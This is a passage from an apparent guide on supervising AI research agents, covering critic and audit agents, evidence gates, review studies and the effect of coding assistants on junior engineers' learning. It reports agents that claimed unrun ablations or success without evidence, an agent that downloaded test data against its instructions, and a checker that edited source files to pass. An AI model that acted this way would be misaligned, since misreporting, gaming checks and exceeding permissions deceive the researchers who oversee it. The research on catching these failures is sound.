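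Goodfire's researchers also chat with a second model about a session that is still in progress, whereas Arcadia's check-ins go to a copy of the running agent. In one case at Goodfire, GPT-5 read the Claude Code transcripts of an experiment and found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire doesn't report how often this method misses errors or raises false alarms. GPT-5 was also new to the work, so it's unclear from this case whether it found the error because it was trained differently or because it hadn't seen the work before.

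A review in a new session may help even when the critic uses the same model as the author agent. The author agent's context window still contains the reasons for every choice, and the model may accept them again. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gave a model only the finished work in a new session. This worked better than two reviews in the original session, where the second review had no clear benefit over the first. The reviews also differed in language, so the comparison isn't quite clean. To review an experiment, the critic also needs the instructions, code and raw outputs, but the researcher can leave out the author agent's explanations.

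The critic can also come from a different company. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares self-review, in which a model checks its own answers, with review by a model from another family. Self-review caught the largest share of errors but didn't significantly improve accuracy, partly because it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. The outside reviewer caught fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement in accuracy. It needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

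The sample was small, with only 18 false rejections by self-review. In 15 of those cases, the false alarm did little harm only because the author model ignored it and returned the same correct answer. An author agent can ignore a correct objection in the same way. A hard gate prevents this with ordinary code that lets a claim into the report only if the run's records contain evidence that somebody specified in advance.

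### Errors that several reviewers miss

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of errors, so 40% remain after the first review. If the reviewers' misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% remain after the second. But the errors the first reviewer misses tend to be the hard ones, and similar models may find the same errors hard. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of what the first missed, 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% remain.

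| Errors that survive | One reviewer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Each later reviewer catches 20% of what is left | 40% | 32% | 26% |

With shared blind spots like these, two extra reviewers remove fewer errors than one independent reviewer would.

A group can estimate how much two critic agents' catches overlap by planting known errors in finished experiments. Suppose it plants 20 errors, the first critic finds 12, and the second finds two of the remaining eight. The second critic caught 25% of what the first missed, but with only eight cases the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 65%. Measuring how much a second critic adds therefore takes far more than 20 planted errors, though 20 are enough to identify a useless critic.

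### Chains of requests and one outside message

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents as both authors and reviewers. Its 280 chains of 20 requests come from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request, and never learned whether that code had passed the hidden tests. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains, at 67%.

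Much of this drop comes from small error rates compounding. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time will get through 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20). This is close to the 39% of chains that the agents completed without ever missing a request or breaking an earlier test. But undetected mistakes also made later requests harder. The same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code with an undetected mistake than on the developers' own code. When the earlier code had passed its tests, the failure rate was about the same whether an agent or a person had written it.

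Cuadron and Gupta then gave each model 2,180 finished implementations to accept or reject. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same author. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but were right only 53% of the time. The next table applies some of their error rates to 100 implementations, 20 of which are wrong:

| Reviewer | Rejected, of 20 wrong | Rejected, of 80 correct |
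|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 | 47 |

These were hard cases, because another agent had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished. A critic would probably do better on rough first drafts, but researchers mostly want it to review work that an agent has declared finished.

The results also complicate the advice to use another company's model. Each of the three GPT reviewers was harsher on other models' code than on its own, without being much better at telling right from wrong. It accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. It also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14% to 34% of its own. Perhaps a reviewer approves code that matches its own interpretation of the request, whether or not that interpretation is right.

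A reliable outside signal helped much more. When the agent was told that verification had failed and was allowed one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent without the message didn't help. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a test passed at first and later broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points. For two of the models, telling the agent once which tests had failed worked about as well as telling it over three rounds that something was wrong.

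The signal is still useful with some false alarms. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The strict GPT reviewers rejected correct code about half the time, so a team that sent all their verdicts back to the author agent might gain very little.

### A gate that demands evidence

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, placed one gate before each run and another after it. The gates work with MLflow, a program that records experiments and gives each run an identifier:

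1. Before the run, an agent writes a contract that names the run, the files it must produce and the expected range of each metric.
2. The first gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve the contract.
3. The agent runs the experiment, which logs its files and metrics to MLflow.
4. The second gate looks up the run and checks that it finished, that every required file exists and that any required metrics are in range.
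5. If a check fails, the agent gets at most two retries at that stage. Only claims that pass go into the report.

Chen tried this on eight small machine-learning tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, the agents claimed success on all eight, and none of the claims had verifiable evidence. With both gates, seven claims passed and the first gate blocked the remaining task. The gates added about 8% to the running time.

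The comparison makes the gates look better than they are. The agents without gates didn't have to log anything, so a check that looks for logs was almost bound to fail them. Chen also tested the second gate alone and reports a 25% hallucination rate, but that gate caught both unsupported claims. The first gate therefore mainly saved time on runs that would have failed anyway. It also blocked a task that the version with only the second gate completed. Each version ran once, and Chen's tables are inconsistent about whether the second gate alone verified five tasks or six.

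A gate still takes few resources to run and its results are hard to dispute, but it checks only what the contract requires. In the parsing example, the wrong result would pass if the contract required only that the run finished, the files exist and both rates are between 0 and 100%. It would fail if the contract also required at least 98% readable verdicts for each model, counted from the grader's raw outputs, because model B has only 80%. In EviBound, agents write the contracts, and one sample contract accepts any validation loss from 0 to 5. A researcher should write the requirements that matter, since an agent could easily set ones that are too loose.

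### Comparing claims with the records

An audit agent can read a paragraph and notice that it exaggerates, which a gate can't do. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a research system that saves every query with its result and a copy of the code. The system's audit agent can search these records. To test how much the records matter, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three systems: DiscoveryAgent, another research system called Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent running in a loop. They altered 25 of each system's claims to make the results look better, then asked an auditor to find them.

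With DiscoveryAgent's records, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 score of 0.965. It did worse with the other systems' records and scored 0.14 to 0.32 with the reports alone. Marking every claim as false would have scored 0.67.

The auditors often missed errors when the evidence was hard to find. One altered claim raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in another file that the summary pointed to. In another case, the altered report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, because the evidence was scattered across experiments.

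Real reports should contain a smaller share of false claims, so more of the auditor's flags would be false alarms. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.965, so the auditor wrongly flags about 3.5% of correct claims. In 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, it would flag 48 false claims and 33 correct ones. Checking those 81 claims is still far less work than checking all 1,000.

Audit agents may also help people find errors. In one trial, eight reviewers each had up to an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had an audit agent and the full records, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The trial was very small, and the effect of the agent can't be separated from the effect of the fuller records.

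An audit agent traced some cached predictions to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against instructions. The team restored an earlier checkpoint and reran the later work with tighter limits on network access.

These tests measure whether a report matches its records, not whether the result is right. The parsing error would go undetected in such an audit, as it does when a person traces the numbers.

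### Rerunning interpretability experiments

A critic may catch errors in the method only by reading and running the code. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) described agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. Others claimed to have tested what caused a model's behaviour but used checks that can't show causes. One agent's "validation" only looked up whether a component was on the list the agent had started with.

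Tan and colleagues built MechEvalAgent to find such problems. It runs on Claude Code and Goodfire's Scribe and has three parts. The first compares the plan, code and report. The second reruns the code and repeats the experiment without seeing the report, and a separate agent then compares the results. The third tests whether the finding holds for a new model, dataset or related task.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) tested a checking agent on 20 interpretability projects by agents and 10 by people. The checker agreed with human experts on over 80% of checklist items. When it couldn't see or run the code, agreement fell to about 45%, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions.

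In one project, the agent's report gave a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three runs. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert hadn't noticed. In another project, the report said the evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis even though the measured performance was −4.2%.

The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had not, though some of the differences came from different readings of the checklist. If all the failures were real and the two sets of misses were independent, both would have missed about 20 × 51/67 ≈ 15 more. The number would be higher if both tended to miss the same kinds of failure. The 20 failures that only the experts found included a report that gave a score of +0.13 for a whole task when the score came from only one part of it.

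The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent took under 30 minutes for most of the agents' projects. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. A critic should therefore work on a read-only copy.

### When the critic may know the published answer

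Another way to evaluate a research agent is to check whether it reproduces a published finding. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tried this with six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that together perform a task. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 studied each component, and its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, as judged by GPT-5.

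One of the tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for this task, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the answer. Claude could guess roughly how another circuit worked from the task alone.

The agent's work showed no sign of this. The agent never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still made mistakes. A simpler system, which explained ready-made results without designing any experiments, scored about as well.

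Suppose a sound investigation reproduces the published finding 80% of the time, and a careless one does so by luck 10% of the time. Agreement is then eight times as likely from a sound investigation as from a careless one. If the model has read the paper and can recall the finding, the careless investigation might agree 70% of the time. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, and agreement is almost no evidence that the work was sound. Goodfire's rediscovery of a published genomics feature also raises the question of whether the model recalled the result.

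Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled values into the experimental results to test whether the agent was relying on those results or on memory. Accuracy barely changed until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The agent was therefore using the results to some extent, but at lower noise levels it could have been relying on memory or still making out the real results despite the noise.

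An agent isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a paper. One paper described a component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but that was where the component attended most strongly in only 42% of 150 new texts.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The published groupings scored better on this test than random ones, and in four of five tasks, higher-scoring groupings also tended to match the published ones more closely. The test checks only whether the components belong together, so a wrong description of what they do could still pass. It is safer to test an agent or a critic on an unpublished finding, or on a model in which the researcher has planted a known behaviour.

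### Which checks to hand over

Agents can do most of the work of tracing reported numbers to the logs, rerunning the analysis from a clean copy, and confirming that every experiment in the report exists in the code. The researcher should still read the raw replies and the lines that define the measurement, because those checks depend on what the researcher meant by compliance, which a critic agent can infer only from its written instructions. In the earlier table of checks, tracing and rerunning took about three hours, and the reading took 70 minutes.

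An agent can also search for errors in the method, as long as it has to support each objection with a failing test, a data row or a line of code. A researcher can often confirm such an objection in a minute. There is no equally quick way to confirm an approval, and most of the reviewers Cuadron and Gupta tested approved nearly everything. For a published claim or a safety case, an agent's approval therefore shouldn't replace any checks people would otherwise do.

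## What junior research engineers now need to know

Researchers used to learn to read raw model replies and measurement code critically by writing experiments themselves. A junior who joins a safety team in 2026 may have to judge an agent's code before writing much of their own. In four recent experiments, people understood or remembered code less well when AI had written more of it. Participants who used the AI to understand the code seemed to lose much less.

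### How the job has changed

In 2024, a junior running the two-model comparison would have loaded the prompts, looked up how to call each model, fixed the crashes and drawn the plot. In 2026, an agent can do all of that. The junior writes the instructions, approves the pilot, reads some replies alongside their verdicts and decides what to run next.

Goodfire expects researchers at every level to take on more "PI-like responsibilities". A PI, or principal investigator, is the senior scientist who runs a research group and is responsible for its results. Goodfire's staff now spend more time planning, writing down decisions, supervising agents and reviewing their output. In October 2025, this shift still applied more to building software than to running experiments.

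In Anthropic's usage logs, the longest series of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average between February and August 2025, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of the job had moved from writing new code to reviewing and revising it.

Not everyone describes such a big change. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. The most common theme was doing familiar work faster (45%), followed by doing work previously beyond their reach (37%). New kinds of work, such as directing agents, made up only 12%.

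### What Anthropic's staff gained and lost

Many of the 53 Anthropic engineers and researchers interviewed in 2025 said they could now work outside their speciality. Engineers who normally wrote server code built user interfaces, and researchers made their own visualizations. A junior on a safety team could similarly build a page for browsing model replies without waiting for a colleague.

Some also worried about losing what they used to learn by accident. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand learns how the whole system works by reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the problem. Claude often goes straight to the problem. One person used to explore every setting of a new tool, but now asked the AI instead and couldn't remember its answers when talking with teammates.

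People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but they may lose those skills by relying on it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". Some of the staff weren't worried. One said the skills could come back if needed, and another doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was. The first answer doesn't help juniors, who can't recover skills they never had. One senior engineer, who had learned to code "the hard way", thought someone starting now would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

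Juniors may also talk to their colleagues less. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came by less often, but admitted that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their team worked together.

An agent also can't tell a junior what only colleagues know, such as which ideas the team has already dropped. According to Fortune (2026), the Claude Code team found that working mostly with agents could get lonely, and introduced pair-programming lunches. Fung, an engineering head at Anthropic, says she learns something every time she watches someone else work.

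Like the survey, the interviews weren't anonymous, and the people most interested in Claude were probably the most likely to take part. The concerns are older than coding agents. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), many developers said AI helped them learn faster but feared knowledge gaps and overreliance.

### Experiments on learning and understanding

Someone who feels rusty may still understand code well, so it is better to test people than to rely on how they feel. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial in which software developers learned Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous programming lets a program do other work while it waits for a reply, and safety researchers often use it to send hundreds of model calls at once.

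According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, had 35 minutes to build two small features. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz they had known about in advance, without AI. The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. They had finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The group without AI ran into more errors while coding, and Anthropic suspects that fixing them taught these participants to debug.

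People who use AI also seem to remember less of their own code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), 55 computer science students solved three introductory problems in C, using either ChatGPT or a web search with the AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but did worse on questions about it at the end of the session. That gap didn't grow significantly over the next 48 hours. The students without AI spent longer on the problems, 24 minutes against 16, which may explain part of the gap.

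Finding errors is closer to what a research engineer has to do. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot. The experimenters then secretly planted four errors in each program, such as a reversed condition, and asked the participants to find them.

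| Study | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on the new library | 67% | 50% |
| Bergh and Vassar | Recall quiz, same day | 53% | 41% |
| Bergh and Vassar | Recall quiz, 48 hours later | 52% | 39% |
| Bergh and Vassar | Students who accurately recalled a line of their code, same day | 85% | 48% |
| Bergh and Vassar | The same, 48 hours later | 65% | 45% |
| Oertel and colleagues | Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% |

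The figures for recalling a line come from one of the ten quiz questions, and Bergh and Vassar didn't test whether the differences between those figures were significant.

In the Java experiment, participants also searched a program they had never seen and found 67% of its errors. Prompting a chatbot and fitting its code into a program therefore gives people some understanding, though less than writing the code does. Participants also remembered less of the AI's code. They said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Using the chatbot saved them about ten minutes of programming, but Oertel and colleagues saw no obvious sign that participants spent that time on extra checks. Ten admitted checking the AI's code only superficially.

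Only one of the four experiments used a coding agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students had up to 50 minutes to build a browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users built better games faster, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent users scored only slightly higher, although they had started with better code. They knew they understood less but still preferred the agent.

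### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

In the Trio study, people used the assistant in very different ways. Anthropic's researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
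| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by themselves, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as those who coded by hand. Those who asked only conceptual questions took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Those who had AI do the debugging got the worst results, and debugging is also the most common daily use of Claude among Anthropic's staff.

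These groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. Someone who asks conceptual questions may simply be a better learner. Anthropic doesn't claim that the way people used AI caused the difference.

The browser-game experiment offers some support. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt. But the seven already knew more about web programming than the six, and even they understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

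Students who asked the agent to explain the code didn't always understand it better. The six who asked averaged only 64%. They may have asked because they were already confused. A general request to explain the whole project may also help less than a specific question, such as what the code does when a verdict is missing.

In the Java experiment, participants took longer to find each error if more of their final code came from the chatbot, or if they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts. This analysis was exploratory, but putting the task into their own words may have made participants think about it.

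### How far the results apply to research engineers

All four experiments used tasks of less than an hour, and no follow-up came more than 48 hours later. A research engineer works with the same code for months, and may learn it gradually by rereading it or fall further behind as an agent adds more. Only the browser-game study used an agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Current agents can do much more before anyone has to look at the code, so people may understand even less of it.

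The experiments' results on debugging and planted errors are more relevant than those on recall. A researcher can open a file instead of recalling a line from memory, but they need to notice that a reversed condition is wrong and, in the parsing example, to know that a missing verdict becomes a 0.

Many of the participants were students, some of whom took part for course credit or a gift voucher. They had less reason to care about their code than a researcher who plans to publish the result. But the Trio study tested mostly junior engineers, on a skill that a junior engineer in a safety group might well need.

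Earlier evidence was mixed. Bergh and Vassar cite one of the first studies of novice programmers using AI, which found no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke objects to readers treating the Trio study as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. This is reasonable because the study shows only that people learned less about one library in one short session. None of the four experiments tested whether using AI makes people better or worse at choosing experiments.

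### Research judgement first, or engineering first

Some people think juniors should concentrate on research judgement and let agents write the code. BlueDot Impact advises this for its short research sprints, where agents let participants try several times as many ideas. In Kirgis and colleagues' test on open research questions, agents lacked judgement more than anything else. Goodfire says researchers develop an intuition, through experience, for when to accept a null result and when a result is too good to be true. A junior who spends months learning syntax gets less of that experience.

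The Java experiment gives this position some unexpected support. Writing the program and then searching it for errors took 17 minutes with the chatbot and 27 without, so people who used AI saved nearly ten minutes, but they missed 8.5 percentage points more of the errors. If 5% of programs contain one error, whether or not AI wrote them, using AI would add about 0.004 missed errors per program (0.05 × 0.085). A missed error would then have to waste about 38 hours to cancel out the time saved. An error in an exploratory plot rarely wastes that much time, but an error in a published claim easily could.

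The case for learning engineering first is that someone has to catch the errors, and judgement learned from wrong results may be wrong too. Say a junior runs 24 experiments in a sprint and 5% contain a silent error, which is 1.2 experiments on average. If each of those errors produces a surprising result, and 10% of the other experiments produce a real surprise, then bugs cause about a third of the surprises. Juniors learn a lot from surprising results, so one who can't recognize a bug may draw the wrong lesson from about a third of them.

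It is also unclear whether people can learn to review code without writing any. In the browser-game study, even the most careful reviewers didn't understand their code as well as people who had written most of theirs. Students with more background knowledge also understood their code better, even when an agent had written it. According to Choudhuri, the underlying problem is that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

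Even BlueDot wants participants to check the code, and few people who favour engineering first would want a junior to write plotting code by hand in 2026. The two sides mainly disagree about how much code someone has to write before they can judge an agent's.

The evidence favours juniors writing a fairly small amount of code by hand, mainly the few lines that define the measurement. A junior who has written these lines once knows where they can go wrong. Loading files, restarting runs and drawing plots teach less about the measurement, so the agent can do these tasks from the start.

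### What employers and training programmes test

A finished program is now weaker evidence of what the person who submitted it knows. In the browser-game study, background knowledge predicted how well chatbot users did on the first task, but agent users scored highly regardless of what they knew.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its own hiring test, in which candidates make a program run faster on a simulated chip. Over 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024, according to *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* by Hume, who leads the performance team that uses the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that the team has had to revise it three times. Earlier Claude models beat more than half of the applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them within the two-hour limit. The new version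 has unusual constraints inspired by programming puzzles. Models have probably seen fewer problems like these, but the problems are also less like the job.

Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for research, describes a similar experience in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*. One of its interviewers wrote a new take-home challenge, and Opus 4.5 solved it almost on the first attempt. Elicit now considers reviewing AI-generated code an increasingly important skill and finds it obvious when a candidate lacks it.

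Employers can also ban AI for part of the hiring process. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's rules in July 2025 allowed candidates to use Claude in take-home tests only when instructed to, and in live interviews only if told they could. The company planned to review these rules regularly, so applicants should check the current ones. For now, it makes sense to practise both with and without AI.

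*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) studied whether tests without AI identify people who have really learned. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and linked them to in-person contests that ban it. The patterns are consistent with in-person contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. This evidence is observational and comes from competitive programming, whose problems, unlike research problems, have known answers.

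Juniors may also face more competition from experienced people. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview that the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because the "returns on intuition" had grown. The Decoder's headline, "Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI", goes further than his quoted words. If employers want intuition from the start, juniors will need to develop it elsewhere, for example in a research sprint or a fellowship. The Trio study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

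### A practice plan

Nobody has tested a training plan for research engineers who work with agents. The plan below extrapolates from short experiments to several months of work, so it is only a starting point.

1. Build a small version of the two-model comparison by hand, with about 50 prompts. Ask AI conceptual questions, but don't let it write or debug the code. The people who worked this way in the Trio study scored almost as well as those without AI. Two days should be enough.
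2. Write the first small task by hand whenever a project needs an unfamiliar library. After that, let the agent use the library.
3. Write down the expected result before each agent run, along with a result that would be too good to believe. This gives practice in judgement even when the agent does all the coding. The benefit is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it.
4. Review the agent's changes file by file if they affect the measurement, and accept the others in bulk. The students who reviewed each file understood their code better than those who didn't.
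5. Before using a result, close the files and write down from memory how a reply becomes a score and what happens when a verdict is missing. Then compare this with the code. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who relied on a memory aid remembered nearly as much as others if they knew a test was coming. A warning may not be enough under time pressure, since participants in the Trio study knew about the quiz but were also encouraged to work quickly.
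6. Once a week, have a colleague plant four errors in a script that the junior wrote and four in one that an agent wrote. Search both without AI and record how many errors turn up.
7. Spend an hour a week working next to a more experienced researcher. Ask which experiment they would run next and which they would drop, because the reasons often aren't in the repository.

After the first two days, the regular exercises take about two and a half hours a week, assuming half an hour for each weekly error hunt and ten minutes on the third and fifth exercises for each of five results.

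The weekly error hunt also shows roughly whether the junior is handing over too much coding to the agent. After eight weeks, they will have searched for 32 errors in their own scripts and 32 in the agent's. The standard error of the difference between the two detection rates is about 9 percentage points, so a gap as small as the one in the Java experiment could easily be chance. If the junior finds 90% of the errors in their own scripts but only 60% in the agent's, they should write more of the measurement code by hand. If the two rates stay close, they can hand over more of the coding and spend the time designing experiments.
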